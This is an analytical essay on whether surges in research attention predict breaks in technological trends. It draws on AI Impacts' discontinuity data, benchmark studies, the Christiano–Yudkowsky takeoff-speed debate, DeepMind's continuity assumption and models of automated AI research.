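AI Impacts came closest to a test across many technologies when it sorted its 38 trends by what they measure. It calls a metric such as the size of a ship a "feature" if it is desirable but far from the whole purpose of most related work. A metric close to that purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker gins in a day, is a "performance proxy". It also separated products from technical measures such as light intensity.

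| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more per trend | Trends with at least one jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 0.3 | 33% |
| All other metrics | 8 | 0.6 | 13% |

Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 metrics combined. This fits the idea that neglect makes jumps more likely. If hardly anyone tries to maximise a quality, it can fall far behind what is technically possible until somebody wants more of it. The Paris Gun, for example, could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, while the previous record Grace knew of was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building. Its main purpose was to frighten Parisians, so its makers could accept poor accuracy and a small payload.

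The comparison has several weaknesses as a test of attention. Technical features had far fewer jumps than product features, so being a feature can't be the whole explanation. The strongest support comes from comparing only products, where features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend and performance proxies averaged 0.3, but the 0.3 is based on only two jumps in six trends.

The trends also overlap. Four series on the heights of structures and buildings had five to eight jumps each, and two series on warships had 17 between them. If all six count as product features, they supplied between half and two thirds of that group's 73 jumps. Treating the heights as one series and the warships as another would still leave about four jumps per trend, so the overlap doesn't explain the high average, but the average does rest on fewer independent trends. If all 38 trends were independent, chance would produce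 a difference this large in the share with any jump only about 0.3% of the time. Because they overlap, the true probability must be higher.

Product features may differ from other metrics in ways unrelated to attention. Trends in the size of objects had more than twice as many jumps as the average trend, and most jumps occurred after 1800, when records are better. Most of the 88 jumps were not robust, so product features may have had noisier histories.

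Large jumps also occur in features that people were already trying to improve. Four of the ten events behind the large robust jumps involved speed across the Atlantic, and shipping lines competed for a title for the fastest crossing. Aircraft produced a jump because they first had to gain enough range to make the crossing, not because speed had been neglected.

AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into each metric. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes into maximising a trend.

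### Effort and progress in larger datasets

Economists often describe the link between research effort and progress with an equation:

*(1/A) dA/dt = θ A<sup>−β</sup> I<sup>λ</sup>*

Here *A* is the level of a technology, *I* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant. The left side is the technology's growth rate. A positive *β* means that progress gets harder as the technology improves. *λ* measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and if it is zero, effort has no effect on the growth rate.

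Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) argue in *Estimating Idea Production* that any serious measure of effort should at least fit the data better than an equation with *λ* set to zero. They often found that no measure did. Effort may still matter, because the analyst may have measured the wrong kind. For chess, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, so the choice of count can create an apparent shift in attention.

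Chess also shows that both counts can miss ideas from outside a field. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural-network methods. Much of the work behind neural networks had nothing to do with chess, so a measure of chess research would have missed it.

Douglas and Verstyuk use a different equation, which combines total computing power *K* with the number of researchers *L*:

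*Y = A K<sup>0.2</sup> L<sup>0.8</sup>*

The exponents come from the share of research organisations' output that goes to wages. Ten times the computing power with the same number of researchers would multiply output *Y* by only 1.58, while ten times the researchers with the same computing power would multiply it by 6.3. On this view, a forecaster should watch hiring more closely than chip purchases.

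The equation fits the number of papers and patents fairly well over several decades, but it is little help in understanding breaks. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI receives a constant share of computing power, so the equation can't account for shifts in attention. They note that the "AI winters", when funding fell in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, don't stand out in their data. But before 2000 their data have only one point per decade, too few to show most such interruptions.

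Their index of benchmark performance also depends partly on research attention, because it gives more weight to benchmarks with more entries and rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks. If researchers rushed into a field and created dozens of tests, the index could accelerate without systems improving any faster on each one.

Separate benchmarks avoid that problem and often show sudden progress. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, sorted 1,079 series of record results from vision and language by the shape of their curves. In 241 (22%), the record stagnated and then rose in a burst. The record might have stagnated because methods had stopped improving or because researchers had lost interest, in which case the burst could simply reflect their return. The shape of the curve isn't enough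 to tell which happened, so shifts in attention might explain these bursts, but the bursts aren't evidence that they do.

The evidence on who sets the records is better. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. Long-running groups that drew on several institutions, often universities together with large companies, were more likely to improve the record. AlQuraishi's explanation of AlphaFold 2 similarly stressed a stable team of specialists. A forecaster might do better to look for long-running collaborations than for a sudden rise in the number of researchers, though success may also keep a group together.

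More effort doesn't reliably lead to better results within a project either. In *Scientist World* (2026), AI agents carried out research, and their scores had little relation to the chip time or number of steps they used. The rank correlations were all between -0.22 and 0.22. But an agent that is stuck may keep working longer, which would hide a real benefit from effort. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign different budgets to the same agents.

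### Scoring past breaks

The table below answers the same questions for ten breaks. The last three columns show whether a forecaster who watched attention could have predicted each break's direction, date and size. For the breaks in training compute, attention means something other than compute, such as the number of papers.

| Break | Did attention rise first? | Could outsiders see it? | Direction | Date | Size |
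|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly | No |
| AlexNet, 2012 | No known rise | – | No | No | No |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Slower growth of the largest training runs, 2018 | No clear shift | – | No | No | No |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Untested |
| Language models take the compute record, 2020 | Not in paper counts | – | No | No | No |
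| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Slightly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Faster growth of the capability index, 2024 | Probably | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| Research judgement in TasteVal, 2025 | No sign | – | No | No | No |
| Mathematics, 2025–26 | Probably | Partly | Yes | No | No |

Shifts in attention would have predicted the direction of the break in five of the ten cases and its rough date in one. There is no good evidence that they would have predicted its size in any of them. These judgements rely on hindsight and probably overstate how well attention predicts breaks, because a rise in effort is easier to find once one knows where to look.

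Older technologies suggest why the size of a break is so hard to predict. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, and its successor came eight years later. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support and thinks that Cyrus Field, a persistent fundraiser, may have changed the date by years. But he could hardly have changed the size of the jump, which came from how much faster an electric signal travels than a ship.

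The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. This shift in attention clearly came before the jump in explosive energy, but the project was secret, so outsiders could not have used it to predict the jump. Even someone who knew the budget would have needed nuclear physics to predict the energy of the bomb.

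In 1986 researchers discovered superconductivity in a surprising type of ceramic, at a temperature that the previous trend would have taken another 26 years to reach. Others rushed to test similar materials, and a much larger jump followed in 1987. A forecaster who noticed the rush could have expected more progress, but no comparable rush preceded the 1986 discovery. In AI, too, impressive early results may draw in the effort that produces a larger break.

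All ten cases in the table are breaks, so we can't use them to estimate how often attention rises without one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* describes one such rise in computer chips. Chip density kept doubling every two years, but maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. As the simple model of effort implies, only a rise well above a field's usual growth in effort should count as a warning.

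Self-driving cars may be another case where heavy attention was not followed by a break. Companies have spent many billions of dollars on them, but METR estimated that Tesla's system improved far more slowly than AI did in software and mathematics. METR did not test the driving data for a break, so its estimate shows slow progress but does not rule out a jump.

### A fair forecasting test

Khanbayov and Kurban offer a partial model for such a test, although they forecast the number of papers and not the performance of AI systems. They flagged a topic in 2022 if it met four conditions:

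- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its count had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

Of 223 topics, 30 at least tripled their 2022 count at some point in the next three years, a base rate of 13.5%. The rule flagged 71 topics, and 19 of these tripled. It was right 27% of the time, twice the base rate, and caught 63% of the topics that tripled.

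Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, which is good practice, but the test was not completely blind because one of the five past surges that inspired the conditions began in 2024. Requiring a topic's paper count to triple was also a weak test. The conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold.

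A test of whether shifts in attention predict breaks also needs a baseline that ignores attention. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, predicted the size of the next record on 254 AI benchmarks from earlier records alone. Their average error was 10.6%, against 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. According to their model, roughly one improvement in fifty should be about ten times the recent size. They also tested an equation with a term for effort against records for completing video games quickly, but it fitted poorly.

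Such a low base rate makes false alarms hard to avoid. If a measure of attention predicted these large improvements as well as Khanbayov and Kurban's rule predicted surges in papers, it would flag 63% of the large improvements and 27% of the others. A flag would raise the probability of a large improvement from 2% to about 5%, so about 19 flags in 20 would be false alarms. The measure might be useful for choosing which fields to watch, but not for announcing a break.

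A fair test could proceed as follows:

1. Forecasters choose the fields and performance measures in advance, including some where they expect no break.
2. They record each field's papers, authors, spending and estimated compute, using only figures available on the date of the forecast. Performance scores and benchmark submissions stay out of the measure.
3. They fix a rule for a shift in attention, such as a field's share doubling within two years.
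4. They also define a break. A threshold of one year ahead of the within-field trend would suit AI better than ten.
5. One model forecasts the date, direction and size of breaks from past performance alone, and a second also uses attention.
6. People who haven't seen the attention data decide which breaks occurred, and the forecasters compare the two models' errors.

If the second model does no better, attention has failed as a predictor, however well it explains individual breaks afterwards.

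A first test could use the 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks that Erdil and Sevilla collected. If one in fifty is large, the data would include about 31 large improvements. A signal as strong as the one for papers would flag about 20 of them, compared with about eight if attention made no difference. A signal that flagged only 11 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The test would be further weakened because one new method can improve many benchmarks at once, so the improvements are not all independent.

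Even if shifts in attention predicted breaks, that would not prove they cause them, since researchers may move to a field because they already expect progress there. Prizes and sudden changes in public funding would help to distinguish the effect of attention from that of expected progress, especially when the money is offered for reasons that have little to do with recent results.

Khanbayov and Kurban list topics to watch in 2026–2028, including AI agents, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and methods that let a model look up documents. If forecasters choose performance measures now for these topics and for a comparison group of topics with no surge in papers, they can check by 2028 whether the listed topics have more breaks.

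## What a break implies for takeoff speed

Shifts in attention predict breaks poorly, but they still affect what a forecaster should conclude from a break that has already happened. Forecasters have argued most about AlphaGo. It came up repeatedly when Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speed online in September 2021, and again a week later when they talked with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. Christiano granted that DeepMind's Go programs had moved well ahead of trend, but denied that powerful AI was likely to arrive in the same way.

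### Christiano's case for smoother progress

Christiano predicted that a technology is easier to improve if people have spent little on it and, separately, that people will spend enormous sums on every technology that matters for powerful AI. Go was neglected, with what he called "extremely little investment in playing better go". To "pull an AlphaGo", as he put it, a large laboratory has to take over a record that individual programmers used to set. Even then, he thought the jump would be worth only a few years of progress.

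Christiano expects leading projects in a rich industry to have made the easy gains already. One team may still improve its own system enormously by learning a trick that its rivals already know, but that doesn't advance the state of the art. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research. A newcomer trying to multiply that effort 64-fold would have needed $640 billion a year. He expected annual spending to reach trillions of dollars before AI transformed the world.

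His examples of crowded fields are translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, where he saw a long slog instead of big jumps. Image recognition is an awkward example, because AlexNet put it three to six years ahead of trend. Christiano treats AlexNet as an early prototype and argues that surprises became smaller as the industry grew.

He also raised his estimate for Go during the discussion. He first put DeepMind's later program, which learned without human games, about five years ahead of its nearest competition. After recalculating from its published ratings, he settled on about ten years ahead of schedule, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". The larger figure is consistent with his argument, since Go was neglected either way, but the change shows how rough such estimates are.

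Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Christiano. By his figures, the United States accounted for about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project took only a couple of per cent of the total. A small part of a very crowded field therefore produced one of the largest jumps on record. Christiano calls this the outer limit of what seems plausible for AI. He adds that it took several more years and tens of billions of dollars before the bomb greatly improved destruction per dollar. He was moderately confident overall, and put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%.

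### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky distrusts explanations made after the event. "We can always tell stories like that about the past," he told Christiano and colleagues, and he didn't recall anyone in AI announcing a year ahead that programs were about to beat the best Go professionals. He was only partly right, since a few specialists had foreseen faster progress, though nobody had worked out how large a jump DeepMind's resources would produce. Yudkowsky did no better at the time, since he didn't disagree with the skilled forecasters who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol.

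He also denies that steady investment must produce steady results. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average, but keeps growing if it sets off 1.001. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. If general intelligence has a threshold of this kind, steady investment could still lead to a sudden change in AI once the threshold is crossed. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage.

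Christiano and colleagues narrowed this dispute to the gap between two AIs. One could improve itself to superintelligence in two years without human help, and the other could do it in two hours. Everyone agreed that the slower one would come first, but not on how much earlier. If it comes more than two years earlier, it will finish before the faster one exists, and takeoff will be gradual. Christiano's rough guess was that the time an AI would need halves each year, which would put the two systems about thirteen years apart. Yudkowsky expects a critical range in which the time needed falls sharply, so the gap might be much shorter than two years.

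Yudkowsky's remaining reply was that investors will crowd in as Christiano expects only if earlier systems look profitable, and that regulation and slow institutions would prevent most of those systems from earning much. Developers have since found the money to increase frontier training compute about fivefold a year, which favours Christiano on this point. But that spending has gone into language models, and it would smooth the path to powerful AI only if powerful AI comes from the same line of work.

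### Where a field begins and ends

The argument from crowding depends on what counts as a field. When the Wright brothers built their aircraft, few people were working on powered aeroplanes, but many were working on flight, including balloons and airships. If a small team builds powerful AI with a new technique, a defender of Christiano could say that few people had been working on that technique, even though AI as a whole was crowded. Almost any winning approach looks uncrowded afterwards, because its inventors were the first to use it. The argument is therefore compatible with both a smooth arrival and a sudden one, so it doesn't predict which will happen.

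Yudkowsky raised a version of this problem in 2021. He suggested that the decisive AI system might come from a "weird outskirt" of a class of technology that earns trillions, and that somebody might invest a billion dollars in that outskirt before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

Christiano responds by drawing the boundary around the task. People who want a valuable result will try many ways of getting it, so the crowd includes everyone working towards that result by any method. A neglected technology can overtake the state of the art on a task that people care about, but he thinks this accounts for a small share of progress. New technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, as solar panels and early cars did. In a valuable field, investors tend to notice a new technology and fund its development before it takes the lead. An attentive forecaster would then see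 its performance improving while still below the record, like the fast-growing field C in the earlier worked example. Secret projects are an exception, because outsiders see nothing until the finished product appears.

This answer makes the theory testable, as long as the forecaster decides beforehand which tasks are valuable. AlphaFold 2 shows why. It jumped ahead of trend even though dozens of groups were competing, but when Yudkowsky mentioned it, Christiano said he didn't know how many people worked on the problem and guessed that the result was worth little money. The field was crowded when measured by number of researchers but not by commercial spending.

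He offered a better rule in the same conversation. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, although a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked for its success. Analysts could apply this rule without deciding where a field ends, but they would need to include failed projects in the cost.

How broadly a field is defined also affects how smooth its progress looks. If a field consists of 100 equally important and independent parts, random variation in their average is only a tenth as large as in one part. Broad fields therefore look smoother even if progress in every part is jumpy. Averaging doesn't smooth out the jumps when one part matters far more than the others, as nuclear weapons did within military technology.

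### What each side would have to predict

Christiano extrapolated trends everywhere and was willing to bet on almost anything measurable, including benchmark scores, wages, robotics and language model revenue. Yudkowsky mostly declined, because he would have extrapolated the same trends over the next few years. He admitted that he could not have picked Go as the field that would break its trend in 2015, and said he would have to bet on a portfolio of fields instead. Cotra suggested a basket of benchmarks, and Christiano said he would accept any way of counting how many broke upward.

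Christiano suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. Smooth growth would therefore count somewhat in Christiano's favour, because his forecast was more specific. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to beating the best people at it. Christiano also expected this to take years instead of the decades it took in chess and Go, so the prediction does little to distinguish their views.

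Predictions about a set of crowded fields would better distinguish Christiano's view from Yudkowsky's. Christiano would have to name the fields in advance and predict that their records will rarely run ahead of trend unless effort has surged. Yudkowsky would have to predict that more of these fields will break from trend than a trend-follower expects, but not which ones.

Such a test may still not cover takeoff itself, because Yudkowsky thinks most trends could continue normally until AI crosses the decisive threshold. But if so, as Christiano pointed out, past surprises can't support Yudkowsky's view over a rival view that predicted the same things. AlphaGo is evidence about takeoff only if it was more likely under one theory than the other.

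### How much one break should change a forecast

Invented numbers show how much depends on attention. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI progress is "jumpy", meaning that capability often breaks from its trend even when effort is steady. If progress is jumpy, a given measure has a 50% chance of breaking over some period. If progress is smooth, the chance is *q*. After a break, Bayes' rule gives

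*probability of jumpy progress = (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × q)*

If attention is known to have shifted towards the field, even smooth progress might produce a break 40% of the time, so the break raises the forecaster's probability from 20% to only about 24%. If attention was steady, smooth progress might produce a break just 5% of the time, and the same break raises it from 20% to about 71%.

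| Attention before the period | Chance of a break if progress is smooth | Probability of jumpy progress after a break | Probability after no break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to have shifted | 40% | 24% | 17% |
| Equally likely to have shifted or not | 22.5% | 36% | 14% |
| Known to be steady | 5% | 71% | 12% |

AlphaGo belongs near the top row, because DeepMind's effort was much larger than anyone else's. AlphaFold 2 is closer to the bottom row. The jump in research judgement on TasteVal belongs in the middle, because outsiders don't know whether laboratories had begun to train for that skill. Periods without breaks are also evidence, and a forecaster who updates only on breaks will expect breaks too often.

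The top row assumes that a shift in attention makes breaks more common only if progress is smooth. If the shift also raised the chance of a break under jumpy progress from 50% to 70%, the answer would be 30% instead of 24%.

Choosing an example after the event has a larger effect. If someone watches ten independent measures, all with steady attention, and reports only that at least one broke, the probability of jumpy progress rises to 38%, not 71%, because smooth progress would produce such a report 40% of the time. Counting all the breaks is much more informative. Jumpy progress should produce about five breaks among the ten measures, and smooth progress an average of about 0.5. A set of measures chosen in advance would therefore be a better test than an argument about AlphaGo.

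With these numbers, the chance of a break in the next period of steady attention starts at 14%. It rises to 16% after a break that followed a known shift in attention, and to 37% after one that didn't. Even a probability of 71% therefore doesn't mean that a jump near human-level AI is 71% likely. A forecaster would also have to consider whether attention will be as steady in the next period as in the last.

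### Smooth in effort, sudden in time

Google DeepMind has based part of its safety planning on an assumption of "approximate continuity". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power, research effort and data that go into them. They do not assume that capabilities will advance without large jumps over calendar time.

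Part of their reasoning resembles Christiano's. When thousands of researchers work on improving something, they divide it into many smaller problems. If the problems depend on one another, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If each can contribute separately, total progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, so it varies less. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first.

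They support this with tests on language models. One study predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within a percentage point from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. Another extrapolated broad benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 points. An error that large could hide a substantial jump, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 17 months at current rates. On single tasks, Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which models went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Both of the cases they describe involved a compute increase of roughly tenfold or more.

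Their plans can tolerate surprises in AI progress that are not too large, frequent or general. They accept that a radically new approach could break the pattern, and that a new training method within the current approach might improve abruptly on the old one, though they consider this unlikely. They also warn that a cheap new way of using models could suddenly make systems already in public use more capable.

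If extra effort caused a jump like AlphaGo's, the jump would be compatible with this assumption. That makes the assumption hard for outsiders to check, because they see only some of the inputs. GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.5 looks like a jump relative to training compute, but it might look ordinary if OpenAI published everything it spent.

Even if capability keeps its usual relationship to effort, takeoff could still be fast, because capability can rise suddenly if effort does.

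### How quickly effort can move

Human researchers take time to change fields, whereas computers can switch to a different program almost immediately. Eth and Davidson (2025) pointed out this difference in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought. They estimated that the hardware needed to train a leading model could at that time run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and could run many millions within a few years. By comparison, the world had perhaps hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, most of them not working on the most advanced systems.

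Suppose a company has a million AI agents and assigns 1% of them to a neglected field, where effort has been doubling every year. Under the earlier formula for effort, raising that share to 32% would immediately double effort five times. If returns to effort stayed the same, this would produce five years of progress at the old rate. The true gain would probably be smaller, because agents working in parallel duplicate some work and may have to wait for experiments. But the company could make the change in days, so outsiders might see no rise in papers or hiring beforehand.

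Some abilities can stay neglected even in a crowded industry, and some of these may hold back everything else. Suppose a research project spends a third of its time choosing experiments and the rest writing code and analysing results. If AI speeds up everything except the choice of experiments by a factor of 20, the project runs at only about 2.7 times its original speed. If developers then target the neglected skill and speed it up by the same factor, the project runs at 20 times its original speed, so the improvement in that one skill makes research more than seven times faster.

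Shah and colleagues are right that bottlenecks usually limit the effect of a jump in one ability. But a jump in the bottleneck itself affects the whole process. People might soften such a jump by moving beforehand to the work AI can't yet do. Eth and Davidson note that if AI automated 95% of research tasks, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%.

### A surge in research effort

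Christiano expected faster takeoff if investment rose sharply late in AI development. He described to Cotra and Yudkowsky a case in which work on self-improving AI went from a few individuals to a $10 billion project at Google within a few years. He had also told Yudkowsky that their views would be closer if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Effort in an already crowded field can still grow tenfold if everyone in it expects to win an enormous prize.

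Automated research could raise effort further without new money. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if AI could do all the work of improving AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Better software would let the same computers do more research, which would improve the software again, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in capability or efficiency for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. By their definition, software has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much useful research. Each doubling then takes

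*2<sup>(1/r) − 1</sup>*

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, they get longer.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Outcome if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 30-fold improvement in the first year, then slower |
| 1.0 | The same | Twelve doublings a year |
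| 1.4 | 18% shorter | Doublings converge on a limit after about 5.6 months |
| 3.0 | 37% shorter | Doublings converge on a limit after about 2.7 months |

In the last two rows, the equation predicts infinite improvement by a fixed date. But *r* would have to fall as software approached physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. Even the 30-fold improvement in the first row would bring large changes, because it would start from AI that could already replace human researchers.

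Eth and Davidson put *r* between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. They cite estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for chess. These estimates measure effort by the number of human researchers, over years when computing power was also growing fast. If much of the progress came from larger experiments, the estimates overstate what extra researchers could do with fixed hardware. Training each new model might also take months. Eth and Davidson think automated researchers could find ways around both limits, for example by learning more from small experiments, but they don't claim to have shown this.

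The explosion they describe requires no jump in capability relative to research effort. Shah and colleagues likewise expect that automated research might make capability jump over calendar time but still grow roughly continuously with effort, because effort would have jumped too. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported steady progress at a time when AI wrote most of its production code. This suggests that automating one part of research is not enough to cause such a jump, perhaps because other parts are still bottlenecks.

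A break caused by a shift in attention is weak evidence that capability jumps without more effort, but it can help show how far and how fast effort can rise. A forecaster who dismissed AlphaGo as the result of a large company's budget would still have to ask who could next increase effort by a similar amount, and whether they would need human researchers to do it.

### Fast compute growth as a rising cost

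Rapid growth in effort can also be a reason to expect slower progress. OpenAI published its 3.4-month doubling time partly as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Ben Garfinkel argues that the same data can support the opposite conclusion. If the progress people had already seen took more computing power than they thought, each increase in computing power had achieved less. Growth that fast was also likely to reach financial and physical limits sooner.

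Suppose a capability score rose by 10 points a year while analysts believed compute was doubling annually. They would credit each doubling with 10 points. But if compute actually grew tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, each doubling added only 3 points. If growth later falls to one doubling a year, analysts should expect the score to rise by 3 points a year instead of 10.

Garfinkel notes that people usually treat rising research costs as bad news in other fields. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research but still discover new drugs at about the same rate, a pattern known as "Eroom's Law" (Moore's Law spelled backwards). Treating AI differently needs a justification. One possible reason is that human-level AI requires a fixed amount of computing power, which analysts can estimate without looking at past returns. Faster growth in computing power would then reach that amount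 sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel doubts that anyone can make every step of this argument convincing.

The same ambiguity affects Davidson's simplest estimate, that takeoff will last eight years. If compute were growing twice as fast as he assumed, the estimate would fall to four years. But if each increase in compute also achieved half as much as he assumed, the gap would double and takeoff would still last eight years. Faster growth in an input shortens takeoff only if the estimate of the gap doesn't depend on past returns to that input.

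Since 2024, by contrast, Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster while frontier training compute has kept growing at about the same rate, so the gain per doubling of compute rose from roughly 3.6 points to 6.7. Taken alone, this suggests that progress became cheaper, but developers spend much of their money on things other than training compute. If those other costs grew fast enough, progress could have become more expensive even as the return on training compute improved.
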